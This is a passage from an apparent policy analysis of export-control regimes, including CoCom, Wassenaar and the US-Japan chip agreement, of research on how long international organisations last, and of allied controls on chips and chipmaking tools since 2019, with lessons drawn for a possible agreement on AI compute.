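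The allies had already quarrelled over a pipeline in 1962, when the United States wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline but could get only an informal NATO resolution. West Germany complied and made three steel companies break contracts worth $28 million. Britain called the resolution non-binding and kept selling, Italy completed its existing contracts, and Japan also kept supplying pipe. By 1965 Soviet mills were making 600,000 tons a year of a size of pipe they had not made in 1961. The pipeline opened slightly late, and the West Germans remembered in 1982 that they had given up business while others took it.

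The second dispute ended in November 1982, less than five months after the ban was extended. In *Reagan letter to Thatcher* (1982), Reagan told the British prime minister that he was lifting the sanctions and called the allies' new consensus a victory. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 66* (1982) records that the allies had promised to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on high technology, and to harmonise their export credits. On oil and gas equipment, the subject of the dispute, they agreed only to examine whether joint controls were necessary.

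CoCom survived this quarrel. In the following years its members added chipmaking equipment and robotics to the list and settled a ten-year argument over computers. The National Academies' 1987 assessment attributes this to the belief that Soviet purchases of advanced Western technology were a military threat, which no ally seriously challenged. The allies had refused to punish Soviet policy in Poland, and punishing it was never CoCom's purpose. The assessment therefore advised Washington to keep political sanctions out of the committee.

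### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, exported eight giant milling machines to the Soviet Union. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied computer controls. The machines could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter. CoCom members had banned sales of machine tools with three or more independent axes, and four of these machines had nine axes.

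King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains how the sale passed two national licensing systems. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian ministry that its numerical controllers were for less capable machines. Both ministries approved the exports, and CoCom had no inspectors to check the shipments. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* called this reliance on exporters' own reports perhaps the greatest limit on CoCom's effectiveness.

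The sale became public in 1987, more than three years after the first machines began running. One account is that an employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom. Another is that the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. If the second is right, the department discovered the violation only through the damage it had done. The rivals that were supposed to watch one another play no part in either account.

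A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The Japanese government imposed a much heavier penalty, a one-year ban on the company's exports to communist countries, which King's College London values at over $100 million. Japan also lengthened its criminal penalties and doubled the number of investigators. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and prepared a new export-control law.

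Members of Congress wanted to punish the two firms directly. The White House opposed their bills and put the responsibility on allied governments and their weak laws (Reagan Library, 1987). In January 1988, CoCom's members agreed to enforce their controls more strictly and to shorten the list of controlled goods (Los Angeles Times, *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*). They later set a deadline of April 1991 for every member to meet a common standard of licensing and enforcement. CoCom was poor at finding violations, but the exposure of a serious one led to real changes in national law.

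### Why CoCom ended

Representatives of CoCom's 17 members agreed in The Hague on 16 November 1993 to end the group, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account of its origins, CoCom ended because a division between East and West was no longer a suitable basis for export controls after the Cold War.

The members' hold on technology had also been weakening. Raanan cites an estimate that the United States led in over 70 per cent of the world's technologies in 1974 and 50 per cent in 1984. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) noted that newly industrialising countries could increasingly make the goods on the list, so members had to either decontrol those goods or bring the new producers into the system. The United States offered easier licensing to countries that cooperated, and Switzerland and Finland obtained most of the benefits.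 But CoCom as a group offered outsiders no economic reward for cooperating and no real penalty for refusing.

CoCom's former members kept their national controls while they negotiated a successor, which took until 1996. Many of the controls agreed in CoCom therefore stayed in force after it ended.

### The four groups that exist now

Today's four export-control groups try to limit the spread of weapons in general rather than target a named bloc. None of them has its own treaty, and each government issues its own licences.

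| Group | Founded | Members | Decision rule | Who does the secretarial work | If one member has refused a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975; guidelines published in 1978 | 48, with Russia and China | Consensus | Japan's mission in Vienna | Others consult it before selling |
| Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) | 1985 | 43, including the EU, without Russia or China | Consensus | Australia's foreign ministry | Others consult it before selling |
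| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35, with Russia but not China | Consensus | France's foreign ministry | Others consult it before selling |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42, with Russia but not China | Consensus | Small secretariat in Vienna | Others may sell, but report it afterwards |

The last column concerns undercutting. If Germany refuses to sell a missile component and Italy then sells the same item to the same buyer, Germany has lost the business and gained no security. A duty to consult lets Germany explain its refusal before Italy sells, but gives it no veto, so it protects members less than CoCom's rule did. Wassenaar protects members even less, because a government learns that another has undercut it only after the other has issued the licence.

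The three older groups have grown a great deal since 1991, when the National Academies listed 15 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 12 of the missile regime and 20 of the Australia Group. The Academies described the Australia Group as an interim arrangement until governments had negotiated a convention against chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, with its own inspectors, but the Australia Group continued. It remained useful because suppliers still wanted to compare intelligence about suspicious orders and agree which chemicals to watch.

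The export-control groups decide by consensus, which has become harder to reach as they have added members. China has blocked India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group for years, although India belongs to the other three groups.

### Russia and the Wassenaar list

Under a consensus rule, one objection is enough to preserve the status quo. In CoCom, a government needed every other member's consent to sell a listed item, so one objection blocked the sale. In Wassenaar, governments need consensus only to change the common list. One objection can keep a new technology off the list, leaving exporters free to sell it unless their own governments act. One objection can also keep an existing item on the list. For example, Russia cannot remove the old controls on machine tools without the consent of the United States.

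This gives Russia a veto, even though most other members now apply severe export controls against it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says a Russian veto is why members failed to agree on several additions. An analysis covered by the trade publication WorldECR (2024) points out that expelling Russia would be difficult because Russia would not vote for its own removal. Russia stays partly to keep the group from turning against it.

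Russia is not responsible for every delay. Adding a technology to the Wassenaar control list can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, which is a long time in the chip industry. Because the negotiations are confidential, outsiders cannot count how many proposals any one country has blocked on its own.

The Wassenaar Arrangement was still doing routine work in 2026. It reports that at their December 2025 meeting, members revised the entries for lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, among others, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. Governments were handling the disputed technologies outside it. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes how EU member states made commitments outside the Wassenaar consensus, which the European Commission then used to add quantum computers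 and advanced chips to the EU's own list. More chips and chipmaking tools followed on 20 November 2026. Wassenaar's members were due to meet again that December, for the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

No member has much reason to close Wassenaar down. Russia keeps its veto, and the others get a common list for most goods while remaining free to control more on their own. But it has little effect on advanced chips, and the 2023 controls on chipmaking tools came about outside it.

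### The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement

American and Japanese officials also made an agreement about chips, although their aim was to settle a trade dispute. By the mid-1980s Japanese firms dominated the world memory chip market. American producers accused them of dumping, or selling abroad below a fair price, and complained that Japanese companies would not buy foreign chips.

The United States and Japan signed a five-year chip agreement in September 1986. Japan promised to monitor the prices of its chip exports to the United States and other countries, and to help foreign companies sell more in Japan. In return, the United States suspended its anti-dumping cases. A confidential side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years, about twice their share at the time. American officials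 treated this as a commitment, but Japanese officials said their government had merely acknowledged what American companies hoped for.

The ambiguity probably made the agreement easier to sign, but it soon led to a dispute. In April 1987 the Reagan administration decided that Japan was keeping neither promise and imposed 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools. It withdrew part of the tariffs later that year, when dumping in other countries appeared to have stopped. The tariffs linked to market access stayed until the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991. This time they put the 20 per cent figure in the main text, with a target date of the end of 1992, and stated that the figure was not a guarantee.

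Foreign firms passed 20 per cent in the last quarter of 1992. This looks like success on the stricter test of effect, but it is hard to know how much of the rise the agreement caused, because demand for personal computers, which used American processors, was growing quickly in the same years.

The two governments could enforce the agreement without joint staff because one could hurt the other's exports and both could consult the same sales figures. But they could not control outsiders. The European Community objected to paying higher prices for Japanese chips and took Japan to the GATT, where a panel ruled in 1988 that part of the price monitoring broke trade rules. South Korean memory makers, which the agreement did not bind, expanded while Japanese firms kept their prices high. An agreement between the United States and China on compute could similarly create openings for countries outside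 it.

When the agreement expired in 1996, Japan refused to renew the market-share target. The two governments replaced it with regular talks, and their chip industries set up a council to discuss trade and technical questions. The European, South Korean, Taiwanese and Chinese industries later joined the council, which has lasted far longer than the agreement and places far fewer demands on its members.

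### The Information Technology Agreement

In December 1996, 29 governments agreed in Singapore to abolish tariffs on computers, chips, telecommunications equipment and related goods. Every WTO member would benefit from the lower tariffs, whether it joined or not, so each government had some reason to let others cut tariffs first.

To deal with this, the negotiators agreed that the agreement would take effect only if governments covering about 90 per cent of world trade in these products had accepted it by 1 April 1997. The first 29 governments accounted for about 83 per cent. Others joined before the deadline, and the first tariff cuts followed in July. A government that signed early ran little risk, because it did not have to cut tariffs until nearly all its main competitors had signed too. The members were willing to leave out the remaining 10 per cent so that they did not have to persuade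 everyone.

Such a rule gives a veto to any state whose share is larger than the difference between the threshold and 100 per cent. An agreement on AI might use shares of compute, which Epoch AI put at 72 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the United States could block the agreement alone, and if China stayed out, every other country would have to join. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the United States and China could start the agreement by themselves.

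The Information Technology Agreement is weaker evidence for doing without a permanent body, because it relies on the WTO. Members wrote their zero tariffs into their binding WTO commitments, and WTO staff serve the committee that oversees them. When the European Union charged duties on some flat-panel displays and printers, the United States, Japan and Taiwan brought a WTO case and won it in 2010. Members were slow to update the list of products, and did not agree on a major expansion until 2015. India, which had joined the original agreement, stayed out of the expansion.

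### What survival goes with

The outcomes differ, and so do the conditions in which governments made these arrangements.

| Case | Shared threat or aim | Who had the leverage | Enforcement | Keeping terms current | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 7 to 17 members | Soviet military power | United States, less so after 1955 | National laws, uneven | Regular reviews, slow removals | 44 years; ended with the Cold War |
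| 1982 pipeline ban, United States alone | Allies disagreed | United States in design, Europe in manufacture | US penalties on foreign firms | None | Under a year |
| Nuclear, missile and chemical groups, 35 to 48 members | Spread of weapons | Several suppliers | National laws | Yes | Still active |
| Wassenaar, 42 members | None that covers Russia | Many suppliers | National laws | Routine items only | Active, but members bypass it for chips |
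| Semiconductor Agreement, 2 members | None | United States as a market | US tariffs | Renewed once | 10 years, then looser talks |
| Information Technology Agreement, 29 members at signing | Cheaper trade | Several large traders | WTO rulings | Major revision after 19 years | In force since 1997 |

A shared threat is more clearly linked to how much an export-control group demands of its members than to how long the group lasts. CoCom's members gave up sales for decades while they feared the Soviet Union, and dissolved the committee when they no longer did. Wassenaar's members have no common adversary, but the arrangement has lasted 30 years, mainly because it requires less of them.

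A dominant supplier seems to matter most at the start. American aid helped create CoCom, but the group lasted almost four decades after that leverage ended. Dominance in one component was not enough to sustain the pipeline ban, because the allies had not accepted its purpose. The Netherlands and Japan are in a similar position over chipmaking tools today, but their firms depend more on American parts and software.

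The number of members has no clear relation to how long a group lasts. The two-member agreement was among the shortest, and groups with more than 40 members still meet. But smaller groups may find it easier to agree on difficult things. CoCom's 17 allies reviewed one another's individual sales, which no current group attempts.

Nearly all the cases relied on national enforcement, so it cannot explain why some lasted longer. It does explain how a group with a tiny staff could function at all, and the Toshiba case shows how much such a group depends on its least careful national ministry. Agreements tended to stay effective where members kept updating them. Wassenaar, for example, still matters mainly for the goods on which its members can agree changes.

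These cases don't prove what makes an arrangement last. There are eight of them if the nuclear, missile and chemical groups are counted separately, but five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. The factors also changed together. When CoCom ended, its members had lost their common enemy, faced new competitors and wanted to trade with Eastern Europe, and any of these might have been enough to end it. Updating may also be a result of survival rather than a cause, since only a group that still exists can revise its list.

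The choice of cases also makes informal cooperation look more durable than it probably is. Active groups publish statements and attract researchers, while governments that discussed a joint control and gave up may have left no public record. A secret arrangement like CoCom could have failed in its first year without outsiders noticing. Larger samples can correct for some of this bias. All eight cases also include the United States, so they don't show whether other large states could sustain such an arrangement without it.

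## Statistical studies of how long international arrangements last

Political scientists have built datasets of several hundred international bodies and recorded which ended. These datasets contain far more cases than the history of export controls and chip agreements, but most of the studies measure only whether a body survived, not whether its members complied or whether it had any effect.

### How formal organisations end

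In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218, or 39 per cent, had ended by 2015. All 561 had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She counted an organisation as dead if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, another body absorbed or replaced it, or it showed no activity for ten years. Replacement was the most common ending, with 61 cases, followed by dissolution with 58, inactivity with 48 and merger or absorption with 40. Only four ended because their treaties expired.

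The defunct organisations lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within 20 years of their founding. Organisations that survived their first three decades were less likely to end after that.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also estimated how organisations' features affected their risk of ending without a successor. Her coefficients imply that security organisations had about an 80 per cent higher risk than economic ones, while technical or scientific organisations had less than half the risk of economic ones. Ten extra members were associated with about 36 per cent less risk. However, states join organisations that succeed and leave those that fail, so a large membership may be partly a result of survival.

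The First World War produced a similar pattern on a small scale. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 had ended by 1929. Those 16 included both security organisations but only two of the 19 technical ones. The organisations that survived had an average of 14 members at the start of the war, compared with seven for those that ended.

### Large secretariats

In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2020), Debre and Dijkstra examined whether an organisation's design affects its survival, using a sample of 150 formal organisations from 1815 to 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if no other body took over its work and it disbanded, stopped meeting for ten years, lost its secretariat or fell below three members. Thirty-six had died, and other bodies had replaced or absorbed another 25.

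Only the size of the secretariat had a statistically significant link to whether an organisation died. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff were less likely to die, even after the analysis controlled for wars between members, economic decline and shifts in power. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that a large staff can help members reach compromises and has jobs to protect.

Missing records may explain part of this result. Exact staff numbers existed for only 100 of the organisations, and most of those without them had failed. Debre and Dijkstra counted a staff as small when the histories gave no sign of a large one, so they could easily have recorded a poorly documented, failed organisation as small when it was not. Governments may also give large staffs to the organisations they most want to keep. Debre and Dijkstra claim only an association between staff size and survival.

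Every organisation in the sample had a secretariat at some point, so the study compares large secretariats with small ones and cannot show how organisations fare without one. Wassenaar's, with 13 staff, counts as small. The evidence that a secretariat protects an organisation comes from much larger ones. Organisations with large secretariats sometimes close too. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) identifies 21 major organisations that had died since 1815, although major ones died at a considerably lower rate than minor ones.

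### Organisations that survive but do little

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as dead in any year when a standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. An active organisation was alive if its members traded with one another at least as much as expected given their economies and locations, and a "zombie" if they traded less. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

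The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, went 18 years without a full meeting before its members met again in 2012. Datasets that record only foundings and formal endings count it as existing throughout that period.

Trade is a crude test, because many other policies affect it and an organisation may succeed at something else. ECOWAS, the West African economic community, did little for trade but came to organise peacekeeping effectively. Gray found that organisations were more often alive if their staff had real authority over policy and their headquarters were in cities where good staff would want to work. But staff authority made no statistically clear difference in the model that compared zombies with all other organisations, so it seems to protect an organisation from dying more reliably than from becoming idle.

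In a later brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) proposed judging organisations by comparing their meetings and outputs with their own past record. She warned that a busy organisation may achieve little, and that a dormant one can be useful because members can revive it easily. The hypothetical data-centre accord, with its annual meetings and punctual notices, would count as alive by these measures.

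### Informal groups

Vabulas and Snidal found that 130 of the 149 informal groups they studied still existed in some form in 2017. The other 19 had ended without a replacement, and 36 of the 130 had become more formal by gaining a treaty, a secretariat or both. Groups that gained both took more than 20 years on average to do so. Vabulas and Snidal knew of no formal organisation that had become informal.

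| Study | Sample | Period | What counts as death | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 formal organisations | 1815–2015 | Dissolution, expiry, merger, replacement or ten years' inactivity | 39% dead |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 formal organisations | 1815–2014 | Disbanding, loss of secretariat or members, or ten years without meeting, with no successor | 24% dead |
| Gray | 70 economic organisations | 1948–2013 | No listing, or listed as inactive, in a given year | 10% dead, 38% zombies |
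| Vabulas and Snidal | 149 informal groups | 1815–2017 | Ten years' inactivity, with no successor | 13% dead |

The way deaths are defined explains much of why the informal groups look much more durable than the formal organisations. The share of formal organisations that died in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study falls from 39 to 20 per cent if replacements and mergers do not count as deaths.

The informal groups are also younger. The 94 that were still fully informal in 2017 were 19 years old on average, so together they had existed for about 1,800 years. Nineteen deaths over at least 1,800 years is a rate of at most 10 per cent a decade. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports death rates for formal organisations, counting replacements and mergers, of 5 per cent in the 1980s, 18 per cent in the 1990s and 8 per cent in the 2000s. This rough comparison shows no clear advantage for either form.

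Informal groups rarely announce that they have ended. Their members can stop meeting, or keep meeting after the group has stopped influencing them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left informal institutions out of her study partly because their deaths are hard to date. When Vabulas and Snidal counted a group as dead after five years of inactivity instead of ten, the death rate in their study rose from 13 to 18 per cent.

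The data may omit groups that failed early, because yearbooks and diplomatic sources tend to cover established ones. If 50 such groups had left no record, the true death rate would be 69 out of 199, or 35 per cent.

Raw survival rates also mislead because states choose informality for particular problems. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that governments prefer it when domestic constraints rule out a formal organisation, or when their negotiators are independent enough to want to keep their freedom of action. Suppose that 10 per cent of arrangements on easy problems end within 20 years, compared with 40 per cent of those on hard problems, whatever their form. If hard problems make up a fifth of informal arrangements and three fifths of formal ones, 16 per cent of the informal arrangements will end within 20 years, compared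 with 28 per cent of the formal ones. Informal arrangements would appear more durable even though their informality made no difference.

The comparison could also be biased against informal groups. Security is the main subject of 32 per cent of them but only 4 per cent of the formal organisations, and formal security organisations die more often than most. A fair comparison would match bodies that work on similar problems, have similar members and began at about the same time.

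No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have compared the survival of formal and informal bodies in this way. *Informal organizations over time* (published online in December 2024) examines a related question, why members delegate more authority to informal organisations. *The new terrain of global governance* maps the membership of all organisations founded with non-binding instruments, which make up a third of those now operating. It finds that formal and informal organisations are similar in size, whereas Vabulas and Snidal, using a narrower definition, found an average of 24 members in informal groups and 37 in formal ones. Results about informal bodies therefore depend heavily on which bodies a researcher includes.

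### Fixed terms and escape clauses

For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and recorded their terms, including how long they would run and how a party could suspend its obligations or leave. She argues that states tend to choose a fixed term when they are unsure how the benefits will turn out, because renewal lets them adjust the deal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The Treaty Series contains only agreements that governments have registered, so a secret arrangement like CoCom could not appear in the sample.

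An escape clause lets a member suspend an obligation in defined circumstances without leaving the agreement. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year of a crisis that makes compliance intolerable for one member. If that member can only quit, and its departure ends the agreement, the agreement has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If the member can instead suspend its obligations for a year and then return, the agreement survives and operates fully in nine years out of ten on average. Using the clause must carry some disadvantage, or members will invoke it in ordinary years too.

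Koremenos expected states to break agreements less often if the terms allowed for uncertainty. Debre and Dijkstra tested a related idea and found that withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures, vague mandates and majority voting had no detectable effect on whether an organisation survived. This is not decisive evidence against flexible terms, because governments may include them mainly where they expect trouble, and members of a rigid organisation can often adapt informally.

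Escape clauses are riskier for chips than for tariffs because a government can restore a tariff after a year but cannot take back the machines its companies have sold in the meantime. The memory that Chinese firms stockpiled in late 2024 shows how much a buyer can acquire in a few months. A fixed term would suit compute better, because members could revise the agreement's thresholds at each renewal.

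### The dispute over compliance

High compliance is as hard to interpret as long survival. In 1996, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom attributed it to treaties that require states to change little. They called the change in behaviour that an agreement requires its "depth".

Suppose a country plans to build 90 units of compute. Under a cap of 100, it complies without changing its plans. If the cap is 60 and the country builds 70, it breaks the agreement but still builds 20 fewer units than it planned. Deeper agreements also give members more reason to cheat. The good record of shallow agreements therefore does not show that a deep one could work without strong enforcement.

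Chayes and Chayes, the leading figures in the managerial school, attributed most violations to ambiguous treaties, governments' lack of means to carry out their promises, and the time that social and economic changes take. They recommended clearer rules, open reporting and technical help ahead of sanctions. They also argued that negotiation can change what governments want. If so, an agreement may have influenced a government even if that government would now act the same way without it.

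In the Toshiba case, the weak licensing systems fit the managerial view, but the companies' lies and the heavier penalties that followed fit the view of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know why each violation happened and have forecasts, made before the agreement was signed, of what each member would have done without it. The evidence would favor Downs, Rocke and Barsoom if violations increased with depth even among governments with capable administrations, and fell when detection or penalties improved. It would favor the managerial school if violations were concentrated where rules were unclear or licensing offices lacked staff, and fell after governments received help. For chip controls, researchers could compare companies' earlier sales plans with their later sales, and compare violations across countries with different numbers of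 licensing officers.

### Permanent bodies and compute

These studies offer some evidence that a large permanent staff helps an organisation survive, but much less that it changes members' behaviour. The record of informal groups suggests that such a staff is not necessary for survival. Gray notes that organisations can do well with no bureaucracy if their members only need to coordinate. That would apply to an agreement on a common AI test method but not to a cap on training.

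The difference between technical and security organisations supports the same conclusion. Shared AI standards resemble the work of the International Telecommunication Union, which was founded in 1865 and survived both world wars. Training caps and joint export controls are closer to the work of security organisations. The analogy is imperfect, because a government might treat even a test for dangerous capabilities as a security matter.

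Statistics on how membership affects the survival of international organisations transfer poorly to a concentrated supply chain. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally cause organisations to end, because on average no single member is critical. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, covered withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that one departure could be harmless while several raised the risk of an organisation's death. But a joint control on lithography depends on the Netherlands, and adding 20 states without chipmaking industries would not make up for a Dutch departure, though it might make the group look safer in the statistics.

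Waiting for ten years of inactivity is also too slow a test for agreements on compute. If the members of an agreement stopped meeting in 2027, most of these datasets would not count it as dead until 2037, when developers would probably have replaced the chips it covered several times. Annual records of licences refused, chips delivered and training runs reported would reveal a failure much sooner.

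## Allies in practice: controls on chips and chipmaking tools since 2019

Since 2019, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted China's access to chipmaking machines without a treaty or a joint agency. Each government licenses its own exporters. The United States has usually imposed controls first and pressed the others to follow, and Chinese firms have used the months in between to stock up on machines.

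### One machine, then three sets of rules

The alignment began in 2019, when the Dutch government stopped the sale of an EUV machine to China under American pressure, at the last minute according to IO+. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, the machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale itself. In this account, US secretary of state Mike Pompeo took the case to Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. China could still buy immersion DUV machines.

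The US rules of October 2022 went much further. They covered AI chips and chipmaking tools, and also restricted unlisted goods and help from American engineers if either was meant for an advanced Chinese chip plant. The United States imposed the rules alone, although one official told Reuters that they would become less effective over time unless other countries joined.

Japan and the Netherlands announced controls in March 2023, after the reported three-way deal with Washington. China's ambassador in The Hague had threatened unspecified consequences. Japan began enforcing its rules in July and the Netherlands in September, and Chinese firms used the delay to buy more tools. A Financial Times analysis of customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of these imports came from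 the Netherlands and Japan.

The allied rules were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced Chinese plants, that neither government would blacklist Chinese chip firms, and that both countries' companies could keep supplying Chinese toolmakers. According to Reuters, Japan also chose not to make refusal the default for licence applications.

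Firms can also avoid national controls that cover only goods leaving the country by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms legally avoided the rule by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS.

### The lists of 2024

In 2024 several governments added the same new items, mainly quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools, to their national export control lists because Russia could block additions to the Wassenaar list. CSIS calls this informal approach "Wassenaar minus one". The United States published its version in September, with an exception that lets exporters send the listed items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The exception made trade easier among the aligned countries but did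 not replace the Chinese sales their companies gave up.

An ally that aligns its controls with America's can also regain the right to decide on each sale, as the Netherlands did with ASML that month. American rules had brought two of ASML's older immersion machines under US licensing. After the Netherlands widened its own controls, ASML told shareholders that it would apply to the Dutch government for those licences instead, according to Amuse on X.

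In December 2024 Washington extended its foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American chip. The rule counts a chip as American if its manufacturer used American machines, a definition that CSIS concludes covers practically every chip in the world. The rule applied to South Korean toolmakers, with the same possible exemption as the country's memory makers. The main remaining gap was that ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, could still service machines in advanced Chinese plants, while their American competitors could not.

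### The AI Diffusion Rule

The controls on tools required the cooperation of a few suppliers. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration turned to the much larger number of countries that buy AI chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere and sorted the buyers into three groups. Close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could not buy at all. The many countries in between could buy limited quantities, or more through approved data-centre operators. The rule also covered the most advanced AI models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

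Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim of these controls as supplying advanced models and large chip clusters to places willing to follow safety and security measures. This arrangement resembled Nordhaus's climate club, with access to chips as the benefit of membership, but the United States alone wrote the terms and assigned countries to the groups.

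One worry behind the rule was that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

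Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Under an older requirement, companies with headquarters in China still needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*), although they could rent the chips. A government that had started to tighten its security rules to get more chips would have lost its reward within four months.

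### Who gained from the gaps

American supporters of tighter controls say allied firms profit when they don't match US restrictions. The second and third rows below come from Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The last row gives Amuse on X's account of the findings from an investigation by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
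|---|---|---|
| China's imports of chipmaking tools, June and July | $2.9 billion (2022) | $5 billion (2023) |
| China's share of ASML's equipment sales | About 15% (2022) | 40% (2024) |
| DUV machines in Chinese plants | Fewer than 170 (end of 2023) | At least 340 (2026) |
| Sales by five US, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to Chinese state-owned firms | $9.5 billion (2022) | $26.2 billion (2024) |

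These figures are good evidence that delay and partial controls let China buy a great many machines, but weaker evidence that allied firms took business from American ones. No American company makes immersion lithography machines, so ASML did not take its extra sales in that market from a US rival. The last row includes American toolmakers, one of which, Applied Materials, gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. China's share of a company's revenue can also rise because other customers are buying less.

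A better test would use sales of etching and deposition tools, which remove or add thin layers of material on a wafer, because American firms compete directly with Tokyo Electron in those markets. If Tokyo Electron's sales rose most at the plants that American firms are barred from supplying, the case for diversion would be much stronger.

### The MATCH Act

The Trump administration made no substantial change to the controls on chipmaking tools after taking office. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to extend them and set a deadline for allies to adopt equivalent controls. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would require American officials to start talks immediately with countries that make the most important tools. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls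 to that ally's machines. The House version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would give allies more time but leave officials less discretion.

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| When US controls follow | Officials certify that the ally has not aligned, diplomacy has failed and delay would harm US security | Officials cannot certify that every supplier country has aligned |
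| Servicing machines in advanced Chinese plants | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both versions claim jurisdiction over any foreign machine with American content, however little. ASML could therefore escape the controls only by removing all American parts from its machines, including chips made with American equipment. Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, which protects South Korean memory makers' factories there. Washington could lift its controls from an ally that aligned its own controls with them, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own.

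The Senate bill describes a negotiated agreement with positive incentives as the most sustainable way to align controls. But under both texts, officials would only assess which incentives might help. The only benefit specified for an ally that complies is relief from US controls.

The House text covers a minimum list of machines, plus others that no country of concern produces in volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Under the Senate text, a Chinese machine is "comparable" if chipmakers outside those countries would be just as willing to buy it as the leader's. As Chinese toolmakers improved, the controls would cover fewer machines beyond the minimum list.

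The bill's supporters say a deadline would give American negotiators leverage and put all toolmakers under the same rules (Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). They also want to stop Chinese firms from buying machines for older plants and later moving them to advanced ones (Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026)). Putting the controls into law would prevent a president from lifting them alone (ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*). That should add credibility to both the threat to allies and any assurance that American firms will remain under the same restrictions.

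Amuse on X argues that the same rigidity would prevent some useful deals. It imagines a Dutch offer to stop servicing the best machines in several advanced Chinese plants and to let Washington verify this, in return for case-by-case licences for older factories. A president might prefer that to a wider restriction that takes effect more slowly, but the bill might not allow the deal. The newsletter is hostile to the bill, but its bargaining argument is sound, because a fixed demand gives the other side less reason to offer anything different, even though it makes the threat more credible.

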